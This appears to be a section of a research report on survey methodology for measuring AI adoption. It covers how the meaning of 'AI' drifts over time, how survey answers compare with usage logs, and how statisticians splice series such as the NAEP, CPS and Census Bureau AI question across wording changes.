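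Agreement is weaker for particular tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used generative AI for. They compared the results with studies that sorted conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot into the same set of tasks. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Researchers who study chats usually don't know a user's occupation, so they put a lot of work under general headings. They classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

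Every series that Crane and colleagues found showed rapid growth, and the rate hardly depends on how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. In the year to November 2025, the share of US workers who used generative AI at all rose by 31%, the share who had used it in the past week by 34% and the share who used it daily by 32%. Whether firms or workers took up AI faster depends on whether growth is measured in per cent or in percentage points. In the year to September 2025, the share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's old question, rose by 68%, about twice the rate for workers, but by only 3.9 points, against 9.7 for workers.

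## How can a change in use be told from a change in meaning?

When a survey repeats one yes/no question, any two results have more than one possible explanation. Suppose the share of people who say they use AI rises from 18% to 27%. True use may have risen from 20% to 30%, with nine in ten users saying yes both times. Or true use may have been 30% both times, while the share of users who recognised what they were using as AI rose from six in ten to nine in ten.

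Every test for construct drift needs information beyond the answers to the original question. Researchers can ask people what they meant, try a second wording, survey the same people again, ask several related questions, have everyone judge the same example, or look at records of what people did. Each method helps only if something else has stayed the same, which is often hard to guarantee with AI.

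### Asking people what they meant

A survey team can hold cognitive interviews about the same question every year or two and see whether people's explanations of it change. The Census Bureau's repeated tests of its computer questions came close to this, but the Bureau was trying to fix its questionnaire, not measure changes in meaning. For a fair comparison, a team would need to use the same script, similar volunteers and the same rules for sorting answers each time.

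Interviews can show that a question's meaning has changed, but not how many answers changed as a result. To estimate that number, a team can add an open-ended probe to the survey, such as "What were you thinking of when you answered?" If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer the probe, the margin of error on any share is about three percentage points. The probe has to go to people who said no as well as those who said yes, because people who no longer count voice assistants as AI may have switched from yes to no.

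Probes also capture only the first example that comes to mind, however many people respond, and what people count as AI may be much wider. Someone who names ChatGPT when asked about AI may still agree that a fitness tracker uses it. The move from robots towards ChatGPT among German pupils is therefore good evidence that the typical example of AI changed, but weaker evidence that pupils have stopped counting some things as AI.

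### Repeating a split-ballot experiment

A single split-ballot experiment, like the American Community Survey test of 2016, measures a wording effect. Repeating the experiment every year can also show drift in meaning, because both halves of the sample experience the same changes in behaviour. If one wording starts to miss users whom the other still identifies, its meaning has probably shifted.

A widening gap between the two figures can be a sign of drift, but the gap can also widen without any. In the example below, 60% of users say yes to a general question about AI, 90% say yes to a version with examples, and no non-users say yes to either. In the last row, the share of users who say yes to the general question falls to 45%.

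| | True use | General question | Question with examples | Gap | First figure ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 20% | 12% | 18% | 6 points | 0.67 |
| Later survey, no drift | 40% | 24% | 36% | 12 points | 0.67 |
| Later survey, drift in the general question | 40% | 18% | 36% | 18 points | 0.50 |

The gap doubles in the second row only because use doubled. The ratio is a better guide because true use cancels out of it, but only if non-users never say yes. If 5% of non-users say yes to the general question, and nothing else changes, the ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.75 between the first two surveys even without drift.

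The method also assumes that at least one of the wordings keeps its meaning. Two questions that both rely on the word "AI" can change meaning together, leaving the ratio unchanged. A question that describes behaviour or names products has a more stable meaning, but it must cover the same uses as the general one. Otherwise the ratio will also change when people switch from, say, voice assistants to chatbots.

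Large surveys already have a way to compare two wordings of a question. Pew Research Center randomly assigns the members of its panel to one of two forms. In early 2025 it put the question "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" on only one form, which went to 2,542 of 5,123 people (Pew Research Center, 2025). A team could just as easily put two wordings of the same question on the two forms every year. With groups of that size and answers of around 30%, the margin of error on a change in the gap between the wordings from one survey to the next would be about three and a half points, or more after weighting, so a slow drift would take several years to detect.

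There is little sign that anyone has separated a change in use from a change in meaning in surveys about AI. The Census Bureau came fairly close when its first AI supplement gave firms a list of technologies alongside the single question. The St. Louis Fed article uses the Bureau's AI supplements as evidence that broader questions produce higher estimates of use. But each firm answered both versions, so this was not a randomised test, and by the second supplement the Bureau had replaced both the list and the main question, so nobody can check whether the gap between them grew. The Real-Time Population Survey repeated its experiment on question order, but only a few months later.

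### People who deny what they said before

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help reveal a change in meaning. Nobody should move from yes to no on "Have you ever used AI?", because anyone who has used it will always have used it. If many people do, one possible reason is that they now mean something else by AI. For example, a person may have said yes in 2021 because they had used a voice assistant, and no in 2026 because they had never tried a chatbot.

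Researchers who study drug use call this recanting. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* defines it as denying at age 18 ever having used a drug after reporting use at 14, 15 or 17. Recanting can be very common. In *Refinement of cg05575921 demethylation response in nascent smoking*, a study of a DNA marker of smoking, 52 of the 448 teenagers interviewed said they had smoked at least one puff of a cigarette. Two waves later, 38 of those 52 were still taking part, and 22 of them said they had never smoked.

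People can contradict their earlier survey answers even when the meaning of a word, such as "cigarette", has not changed. Embarrassment, forgetting and careless answers can all cause this, and careless answers matter more than one might expect when few people have done the thing in question. Suppose that 10% of people have used AI and always say so, while 2% of the rest say yes by mistake each time. The first survey finds 11.8% saying yes, including 1.8 points from mistakes. Nearly all of the people who made that mistake will say no next time, so about 15% of those who first said yes will change their answer, even though nobody's understanding of "AI" has changed.

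Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people to make the same two-way choice twice within one survey, a few questions apart, which left no time for meanings to change. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, nearly half the rate that random answers would produce. Rewriting four questions to meet best practice made no significant difference. Most of these questions asked people to choose between policies or candidates, and people should be steadier about whether they have used a product. But a panel still needs a baseline for this instability. A team could ask some people the AI question again within the same survey or a couple of weeks later, and treat only contradictions above the rate found in that retest as possible drift.

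Jenke and King also point out that any such comparison assumes that nothing relevant happened between the two interviews, that people don't remember their first answer, and that those who drop out are as stable in their answers as those who stay. The first and third assumptions are easy to meet when the interviews are minutes apart. Studying drift requires interviews several years apart, and by then people have forgotten their earlier answers, but many have left the panel.

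When people drop out of a panel, the share who use AI can rise even if nobody changes their behaviour. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, surveyed a panel in the United States six times between September 2024 and July 2025. The share who used AI systems rose from 76% to 89%, while the number of participants fell from 1,007 to 514, according to *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft guide to the data. There were therefore about 766 users and 241 non-users in the first survey, and 459 users and 55 non-users in the last. The same change would have occurred if 60% of users and 23% of non-users had stayed and nobody had changed their behaviour. Comparing the first and last answers of the people who stayed would remove this problem, and the institute has released the data needed to do it.

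The same data could reveal contradictions in people's answers. The last questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, still offers the answer "I have never used AI systems", and its definition of AI includes Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT. But the survey ends early for anyone who says they don't use language-based AI and aren't open to using it soon, so some of the people most likely to contradict themselves would never see that option. There appears to be no published count of such contradictions for this panel or any other survey of AI use.

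### Sets of questions and measurement invariance

When a survey asks several questions about one thing, such as attitudes to AI, researchers can check whether the answers still fit together in the same way. The usual model for each question is

answer = τ + λ × construct + error

The construct here is a person's attitude, which nobody observes directly. Each question has its own λ (lambda), which is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit, and its own τ (tau), which is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. By convention, zero is the average attitude at the first survey. The error is everything else that affects an answer.

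There are three levels of measurement invariance, each stricter than the last.

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same construct at both dates, though τ and λ may differ.
- Metric invariance means that each question also keeps its λ. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
- Scalar invariance means that each question keeps its τ as well. Only then does a change in the average answers show a change in the average attitude.

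Suppose people rate the statement "AI makes everyday life easier" from 1 to 5. At the first survey τ is 3.0, λ is 0.8 and the average attitude is zero, so the average answer is 3.0. Three years later the average attitude is still zero, but AI has become part of ordinary phones and people agree with the statement more readily, whatever they think of AI. If τ is now 3.4, the average answer has risen by 0.4 to 3.4 with no change in the average attitude.

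This one question can't show that, because a real improvement in attitude of 0.5 would also have raised the answer by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a second statement, "I would like to see more AI in public services", has a λ of 0.6, the same improvement would raise its average by 0.3. If its average stays where it was, a general change in attitude is a poor explanation for the first result. To test this formally, researchers fit the model to both surveys, first letting τ and λ differ between them and then holding each equal, and check whether the fit becomes noticeably worse.

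*Validation of the Organizational-Based General Self-Esteem Scale*, which is not about AI, reports a scale that passed tests of measurement invariance. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the configural model scored 0.960, the metric model 0.961 and the scalar model 0.958. Many researchers treat a fall of more than 0.01 from one model to the next as a warning, so the scale seems to have measured the same thing in both waves.

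The test can miss a change in meaning that affects every question, which matters a great deal for AI. If the τ of every question rises by 0.5 times its λ, the answers are exactly what a real improvement of 0.5 in attitudes would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. Every question in an AI attitude scale contains the word "AI", so when people start to picture a helpful chatbot instead of a robot, all their answers may move together and the scale could still pass the test.

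No one appears to have published a test of whether an AI attitude or AI literacy scale keeps its meaning over several years. Researchers have run a weaker test, giving the same scale to the same people twice. *Attitudes towards AI* did this with 150 German students, about 31 days apart, and *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* found a correlation of 0.856 between two rounds of a generative AI scale among 378 postgraduates in China. A high correlation means that people keep their places relative to each other, but it would have been just as high if every student's answer had risen by 0.4.

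*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave study of how far people accept AI in decision-making, gave everyone the same explanation of AI before the questions. This should reduce drift in meaning, but it can't show how much remains, since people may read the same explanation with different products in mind. In the first wave, the researchers also measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their understanding of terms such as "neural networks". In the second, they used only a general digital skills scale, so the AI literacy answers can't be tested for invariance between waves.

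Better data may come from scales designed for large panels. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* describes a six-question scale already tried out in Germany and the United States. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* describes another, checked with 30 interviews and 1,084 online respondents, all at one point in time. If panels repeat these questions unchanged for several years, researchers can run the test.

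Invariance testing is less useful for figures on adoption. It needs several questions, and it assumes that the answers all reflect one underlying factor. That is reasonable for attitudes but not for Eurostat's list of AI technologies, because a firm that analyses text with AI has no particular reason to own a self-driving vehicle.

### Rating the same imaginary person

An invariance test checks for a stable point of comparison among a survey's questions. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, added one to the survey using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves on a scale, then rate the imaginary people on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, King and colleagues attribute differences in those ratings to differences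 in how respondents use the scale.

The method was designed for comparing countries, but it could also compare years. Suppose survey respondents rate how heavily they use AI, from 1 for "hardly at all" to 5 for "very heavily". They then use the same scale to rate a fictional person, Maria, who asks a chatbot for help with one email a week. In 2023 a man rates both himself and Maria 3. In 2026 he rates himself 3 again, but Maria 2. His rating of himself hasn't changed, but he has gone from using AI about as much as Maria to using it more. His idea of heavy use has become stricter as the people around him have taken up AI.

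The simplest correction records only whether each person's answer is below, level with or above their own rating of the vignette. Using more vignettes gives finer distinctions. A statistical model can correct the answers even when only some respondents rate the vignettes, which saves survey time.

This assumes that people understand the description in the same way each year and judge themselves by the standard they apply to Maria. But some people may judge themselves more generously, and "asks a chatbot" probably brought a different product to mind in 2021 than it does now.

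Awareness is a bigger problem for vignettes, which can correct for changes in what people count as AI but not for changes in whether they notice it. With embedded AI, a lot of the error comes from not noticing. A vignette can describe a woman whose phone uses AI to sort her photographs and ask whether she uses AI. If fewer people say yes each year, their idea of what counts as using AI has narrowed. But the vignette tells them that the woman's phone uses AI, and many of them don't know that their own phones do too.

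None of the large surveys of AI use seems to include anchoring vignettes. YouGov's question about whether ten technologies are examples of AI comes closest, since everyone judges the same technologies. If it were asked again each year, it would directly show how what people count as AI is changing.

### Comparing answers with records of use

Computers log much of what people do with them, so researchers can compare survey answers with these logs. If they can match each person's answers to that person's logs, they can work out the chance that a user says yes, which is one of the unknowns in the formula for reported use. Repeating this at a later date would show whether that chance had changed.

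Studies of older media suggest that reported AI use may differ from actual use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reviews research finding that Facebook users overestimate how long they spend on the site but underestimate how often they visit, and that TikTok users also tend to overestimate their time. The direction of the error can therefore depend on whether a survey asks about hours or visits, so no single correction would fix both.

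#### Browsing records

*What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, 13% of them visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool. In Pew's August 2024 survey, a third of adults said they had used a chatbot at some point.

The 20-point gap is not evidence that people exaggerate. The survey covered any use at any time, while the records covered one month of web browsing on registered personal devices. The records left out phone apps and most work computers, where a lot of chatbot use takes place. Both differences would make the logged figure lower even if every survey answer was true.

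The records are more useful for studying AI that people don't choose to use. In the group, 58% ran at least one search that produced an AI summary, and the researchers could count these summaries whether or not anyone noticed them. But the figure measures only what search engines displayed, not who read it. The researchers also retrieved the pages in April, so some people may have seen something different when they searched in March.

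#### Donated chat histories

Chat histories show more than browsing records, and some researchers ask people to donate them. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared survey answers from 24 ChatGPT users with histories from 24 donors. The survey answers and histories roughly matched on sessions a day and minutes per session, though the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week. They differed much more on how people used ChatGPT. The share of people who typically wrote a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

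Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so some of these differences may be between the two groups of people rather than between what people say and what they do. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 people's answers with their own histories, which held 140,000 prompts. It studied people who ask a chatbot to make personal judgments and decisions for them, such as whether to quit a job. When the chatbot had a role of this kind among the three most common uses in a person's history, the person ranked that role low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles.

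The under-reporting was not uniform, so as personal advice becomes a larger part of chatbot use, surveys that ask what people use AI for will miss more of it. Behaviour would then appear to change more slowly than it really does. But 52 people willing to share their chat histories are an unusual group, and the AI model that sorted their prompts into roles made errors.

Researchers can partly test whether donors differ from other users. Sehgal and colleagues compared established ChatGPT users who agreed to a further donation with those who did not. The medians were practically the same, at 0.252 conversations a day for donors and 0.259 for non-donors. This result is reassuring only about the last step of recruitment, because everyone in the comparison had already agreed to take part in a study of their ChatGPT use.

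Companies can link usage records to survey answers without asking users to donate their data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) showed some users 11 questions in a pop-up and linked their answers to their accounts. Such a study could estimate how often users deny using AI, but not how often non-users claim to use it, because everyone who sees the pop-up is a user.

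Even a record of what people did during a survey can be ambiguous. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tracked copying and pasting during a survey, then asked people at the end whether AI had helped them fill it out. Among workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 38.8% said yes, and the copy-paste check had flagged 89.5% of them. The rest may have used AI without copying anything, or may have ticked yes at random. On Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, nobody said yes.

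#### What chat logs measure

The strongest objection to using logs as a check comes from Bick and colleagues. Companies' published figures usually give each task's share of all chats. The economists show that this share combines several things:

share of chats = (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time) ÷ total chats

Suppose that two tasks are equally common and workers use AI for them equally often, but debugging a program takes ten messages and drafting an email takes one. Debugging will then produce ten times as many messages. The same problem affects trends in each task's share of messages. If a better model fixes in one reply what used to take five, the number of messages falls although people use AI just as much. The published analysis of ChatGPT counts single messages, while those of Claude and Copilot count whole conversations.

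Classifiers also misfile some work because they don't know users' occupations. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. In the official list of tasks, this belongs under researching topics in the professor's field, but a classifier that sees only the text may well file it under data analysis, which is not on the list for economics professors.

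Across 332 types of task, the correlation between the survey's figures and the chat figures was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. When the economists merged the tasks into nine broad groups, the correlations rose to 0.58, 0.56 and 0.20. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from putting similar tasks in different categories, but a good part of it remains. A low correlation doesn't show which source is wrong, and the survey is the economists' own. They acknowledge that it misses AI use that workers aren't aware of, which a log could catch.

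The criticism most weakens claims about what people use AI for. Finding out whether someone opened a chatbot last week doesn't require classifying conversations, and the main difficulty there is whose use a log covers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) estimated the effect of AI on employment several times, changing only the platform whose logs they used. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and logs from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave estimates in opposite directions. Logs from a single platform can't represent the whole workforce, and the platform's mix of users may change from year to year.

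Logs can also go stale, much as survey questions do. Chapekis and colleagues had to choose which websites and terms counted as AI, and such a list will need updating as chatbots move into phones, browsers and office software. A tracker that covers only websites could then record falling use while people used AI more. To separate drift from a real change in use, researchers would have to link the same people's answers and records on at least two dates, with tracking that covers the same kinds of use each time, which none of these AI studies did.

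## Can a trend continue after the question changes?

When a survey team replaces a stale question, the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. The team can start a new series, or it can estimate how much the new question changed the answers and use that estimate to restate the old figures, which statisticians call splicing or backcasting. How well this works depends mostly on whether the team asked both versions at the same time.

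### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme, has tracked the reading of American schoolchildren since 1971. On its 1986 test, scores were much lower than in 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds, but slightly higher for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's executive director called this "a real mystery" and that the programme delayed the results by at least four months.

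Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out NAEP's changes to the test itself, and they had no data to estimate the effect of those changes. An outside panel agreed that the drop in reading scores did not reflect a real fall in achievement, according to Education Week (1988).

To investigate the apparent drop in reading scores, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to pupils in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that scores had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably arose because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that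 NAEP still left the 1986 scores out of its trend because nobody fully understood them. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which is almost identical to Duncan's advice.

Zwick (1992) later gave a more cautious explanation, attributing the drop "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions. Either way, the rule applies to more than a question's wording, because the measure includes whatever surrounds the question. By that standard, Pew has changed its measure of how often Americans interact with AI, even though the question's wording has stayed the same since 2022.

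The researchers also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive tests. NAEP now has two sets of tests. One allows direct comparisons back to the early 1970s, and the other has trends from the early 1990s. The two trend lines don't quite match in the years they both cover.

### When the same question misstates change

The rule has exceptions. Tom W. Smith worked on the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked Americans about their lives and attitudes since 1972. In *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005), he made Duncan's advice the first of two "laws". The second is "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change."

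Smith gives several examples of survey questions that became outdated. The GSS used to ask about public spending to "halt the rising crime rate", but in most of the 15 years before Smith wrote, crime did not rise. The GSS's top income group began at $25,000 in 1972, and by 2004 inflation and growth had pushed that up to $110,000. In 1937 Gallup asked whether people would rather get national news from a newspaper or the radio, which were then the main sources of news. After television arrived, the same question would have left out a main source.

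Smith did not think such cases were common. Of ten basic background questions on the GSS, six stayed the same from 1972 to 2004. But he points out that some of the best examples of outdated questions involve technology, because a new technology can replace an old one very quickly. The second law is therefore likely to apply to AI questions more often than to questions about age or education.

The GSS kept some of its trends going by overlapping the old and new measures. From 1984 onwards, it gave random parts of its sample different wordings of the spending questions. When the census adopted a new system for classifying jobs, GSS staff coded the answers under both systems from 1988 to 1990. Smith advises never simply replacing an old measure with a new one. The Census Bureau appears to have replaced its AI question in November 2025 without such an overlap.

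### The 1994 redesign of the unemployment questions

The best-known overlap of this kind involved the Current Population Survey's main questions, which cover work and unemployment. By the early 1990s they were more than twenty years old. Interviewers asked anyone who "appears to be a homemaker" whether they had spent most of the past week keeping house. The word "layoff" had also changed meaning, from a temporary spell without work before being called back to, for most people by the late 1980s, a permanent job loss.

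In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau introduced new questions in the Current Population Survey (CPS) and moved its interviews, most of which had been on paper, to computers. Polivka and Miller (1998) describe a two-stage parallel run of the old and new versions in *The CPS after the Redesign*.

1. From July 1992 to December 1993, a separate sample of 12,000 households a month answered the new questionnaire, while the main survey of 60,000 households kept the old one.
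2. In January 1994 the two surveys swapped. The main survey took the new questionnaire, and the smaller one used the old questionnaire until May.

The first stage suggested that the new questionnaire would raise the unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points. If so, the smaller survey should have shown the lower rate after the swap, because it now had the old questions, but its rate stayed higher.

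Something about the smaller survey itself was raising the figure, whichever questionnaire it used. Its interviewers had fewer households each, so they had more time to pursue people who did not answer at first, and its supervisors had more time to deal with problems. With two stages, Polivka and Miller could separate this effect from the effect of the questionnaire:

gap before the swap = effect of the smaller survey + effect of the new questionnaire

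gap after the swap = effect of the smaller survey − effect of the new questionnaire

Each gap is the smaller survey's unemployment rate minus the main survey's. Half the sum of the gaps gives the effect of the smaller survey, and half the difference gives the effect of the new questionnaire. The full calculation, which also allowed for sampling error, put the smaller survey's effect at 0.41 percentage points and the questionnaire's at 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. So about four-fifths of the original 0.5-point gap came from the smaller survey rather than the new questions.

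This method assumes that each questionnaire worked the same way before and after the swap. A separate estimate, based on employers' payroll figures and unemployment benefit claims, also put the change at about 0.08 points, although it included the effect of new population weights.

The first stage did better on other measures. The share of women in work was estimated to rise by 0.7 points, compared with a final estimate of 0.84. The share of men in work was estimated to fall by 0.6 points, compared with a final estimate of 0.25. If the parallel run had stopped at the end of 1993, anyone who used it to restate old unemployment rates would have wrongly added half a point.

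#### Adjustment factors

Polivka and Miller published two sets of adjustment factors for researchers who wanted to compare figures from before and after 1994. One set multiplies the old figure and the other adds to it.

| Measure | 1993 average | Multiply by | Or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.8% | 1.009 | 0.08 points |
| Unemployment rate, men aged 65 or older | 3.2% | 1.69 | 1.93 points |
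| Share of women in work | 54.1% | 1.016 | 0.84 points |
| Share of workers who are part-time | 17.5% | 1.098 | 1.73 points |
| "Discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking, as a share of people outside the labour force | 1.72% | 0.50 | −0.78 points |

The overall unemployment rate hardly moved, but the rate for older men rose by more than two-thirds. So a factor that is right for the whole population can be badly wrong for a group within it.

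The choice between multiplying and adding matters little near the date of the overlap. For older men, the 1993 rate of 3.2% becomes 5.4% by multiplying and 5.1% by adding. But for a year when the old figure was only 1.6%, multiplying gives 2.7% and adding gives 3.5%. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplying for comparisons over long periods, because it takes account of how high the figure was at the time. However, multiplying changes the size, in percentage points, of every past rise and fall, and adding does not.

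The Bureau of Labor Statistics left its official figures unchanged and let researchers decide whether to apply the factors.

#### The cost of an overlap

Parallel runs are expensive when the expected shift is small. In the 1980s, the US agencies did not adopt changes to the survey that a national commission had recommended because they lacked the money for a large overlap. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017), a review of methods for survey redesigns, reports that Australia's statistical office would need to run the old and new surveys side by side, both at full size, for 18 months to detect a 2.5% shift in the number of unemployed people.

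The shift in the Census Bureau's AI figure was far larger than that, so a much smaller overlap would have been enough. Each two-week panel gets roughly 20,000 replies, so sending each wording to half of one panel would have measured the shift to within about one percentage point, or a somewhat wider margin after weighting. The Bureau had split a sample this way before. When it tested new income questions in 2014, it gave about 70% of the sample the old questionnaire and 30% the new one (Rothbaum 2015, *Bridging a Survey Redesign Using Multiple Imputation*).

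### Estimating a shift from the series alone

If there was no overlap, statisticians can try to estimate the level shift from the published figures. The Dutch statistical office had to do this after 2005, when it replaced its crime survey without a parallel run because of budget cuts. The new survey had different questions and used telephone interviews as well as visits. The number of offences that people reported jumped while the government was running a strong campaign to reduce crime.

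The office's statisticians fitted a model of this form to the whole series:

reported figure = trend + seasonal pattern + shift × (0 before the change, 1 after it) + error

An intervention model extends the earlier trend past the date of the change and treats any sudden, lasting departure from it as the effect of the new question. Statisticians used this approach in the 1980s to estimate how much Britain's seat-belt law reduced road casualties. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) adapted it to survey redesigns.

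This costs almost nothing, but the model can't separate the effect of a new question from a real change that happened at the same time. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam give the example of a redesign that coincides with the start of a financial crisis. The estimate also takes time to settle, because one or two readings after the change could be unusual. In simulations based on the Australian survey, this took about 12 months. After the 2005 crime survey, the Dutch office used small parallel runs for later redesigns of that survey. A small parallel run can also give the model a first estimate, which later readings improve.

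In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the answers to the Census Bureau's old AI question and found that growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls this exploratory because a computer chose the date that fitted best. At the faster rate, the old question would have given a figure of about 10.7% by mid-November 2025, which puts the shift from the change in question at 6.6 points. If adoption happened to jump that autumn, the shift would be smaller, but there would be no way to tell from the series.

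A related series can help separate a real change in AI use from a shift caused by new wording. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Goldschlag found that, under the old wording, the answers predicted actual use six months later quite well, including the faster growth of 2025. Firms' forecasts from spring 2025 are therefore a rough guide to how they would have answered the old question that November.

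### Restating the AI figure for early 2024

Suppose an analyst wants to know what percentage the new AI question would have produced at the start of 2024, when the old question produced 4.6%. The two readings nearest to the change are 10% in September 2025, under the old wording, and 17.3% in November, under the new wording. Analysts commonly use these readings in three ways to make the estimate.

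The first is to multiply. The new figure is 1.73 times the old one, so 4.6% becomes 4.6 × 1.73 = 8.0%.

The second is to add. The new figure is 7.3 points higher than the old one, so 4.6% becomes 11.9%.

The third is to shift the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a constant. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who don't. They were 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 under the old wording and 0.173 ÷ 0.827 = 0.209 under the new one, which is 1.88 times as high. At the start of 2024, the odds under the old wording were 0.046 ÷ 0.954 = 0.048. Multiplying by 1.88 gives 0.091, so the estimated share under the new wording is 0.091 ÷ 1.091 = 8.3%.

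| Method | Early 2024, restated | Growth to November 2025 (17.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.73 | 8.0% | 2.2-fold, or 9.3 points |
| Add 7.3 points | 11.9% | 1.5-fold, or 5.4 points |
| Shift the log-odds | 8.3% | 2.1-fold, or 9.0 points |

All three methods use the same data, but one suggests that AI use grew by about half in under two years and the other two suggest that it more than doubled.

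Adding is the least plausible of the three here. It implies that if no firm had said yes to the old question, 7.3% would still have said yes to the new one. Multiplying can give impossible results for high figures, such as 104% for a group of firms where 60% said yes to the old question. Shifting the log-odds always gives a share between 0% and 100%, and for small shares it gives nearly the same answer as multiplying, which is why those two rows are so close. Its result may still be wrong, because all three methods have the same two flaws.

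One problem is that the readings are about two months apart, so some of the difference between them is real growth. Using Poleg's faster rate to bring the old reading forward to 10.7% reduces the multiplier from 1.73 to about 1.6. The restated figure for early 2024 then falls from 8.0% to 7.4%, and growth rises from 2.2-fold to 2.3-fold. The correction is fairly easy and changes little, unless adoption jumped during those two months.

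The other, much more serious flaw is that all three methods assume the wording effect was the same in early 2024 as in late 2025. The ratio between the two wordings may have changed as firms used AI in more business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that by the winter of 2025–26, 43% of the firms that used AI used it in more than three functions. Nobody asked firms in early 2024 about all their functions, so the ratio at that time is unknown.

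If AI use began in production and spread to the office later, the new question would have added few users to the early 2024 count. With a ratio of 1.3, the restated figure would be 6.0%, and growth to November 2025 would be 2.9-fold. If office uses came first and production caught up, the ratio would have been higher in 2024 than in 2025. With a ratio of 2.5, the restated figure would be 11.5%, and growth would be only 1.5-fold. The first scenario seems more likely because chatbots spread quickly through office work, but the second is still consistent with the figures.

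The ratio was also much higher in manufacturing than in professional services. If professional services firms made up a larger share of users in early 2024 than in late 2025, the national ratio would have been lower in early 2024, even if the ratio within each industry had stayed the same.

Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam describe the same difficulty with industry classifications. European countries replaced their old classification because the economy had changed. For the same reason, a conversion rate measured at the changeover is a poor guide to earlier years. The Census Bureau's AI question has the same problem, because the uses that the old wording left out probably did not grow at the same rate as the others.

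### When to splice and when to leave a gap

Splicing is defensible when the survey team has measured the shift with an overlap, the period to restate is short, and there is good reason to think the wording effect was stable. The Dutch labour force survey roughly met these conditions. It changed its methods in 2010 and again in 2012, each time with a six-month parallel run at full size for households' first interviews. The first change raised the estimated number of unemployed people by 55,000, and the second lowered it by 2,000. The statistical office kept publishing figures at the old level until 2012, then moved to the new level and restated the past figures, so readers had to deal with only one revision. Even there, van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam call it a strong assumption that the shift was constant over time, and the two changes made the estimates less certain for a while.

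Even without an overlap between the old and new questions, a spliced series on AI use can support a weak claim, such as that use grew. For use to have stayed flat from early 2024 to late 2025, the new question would have had to find 3.8 times as many users as the old one in early 2024, compared with about 1.7 times as many in late 2025. This is hard to believe, so use almost certainly grew. Whether it doubled depends on the method and on the unknown ratio between the two questions in early 2024, and a chart that joins the two series with a single line hides this uncertainty.

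It is better to show the break in this case. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, plots the two wordings as separate series and warns readers not to mistake the jump between them for growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers only readings from December 2025 on, which avoids the problem but leaves out the earlier history. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses only the old series, which had reached 9.7% by early August 2025, and prints the exact question under its chart.

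Statistical offices can also publish their estimate of the shift and leave the old figures as they are. But users then have to construct a long series themselves, although the office knows the data best. The Census Bureau has published no such estimate for its AI question.

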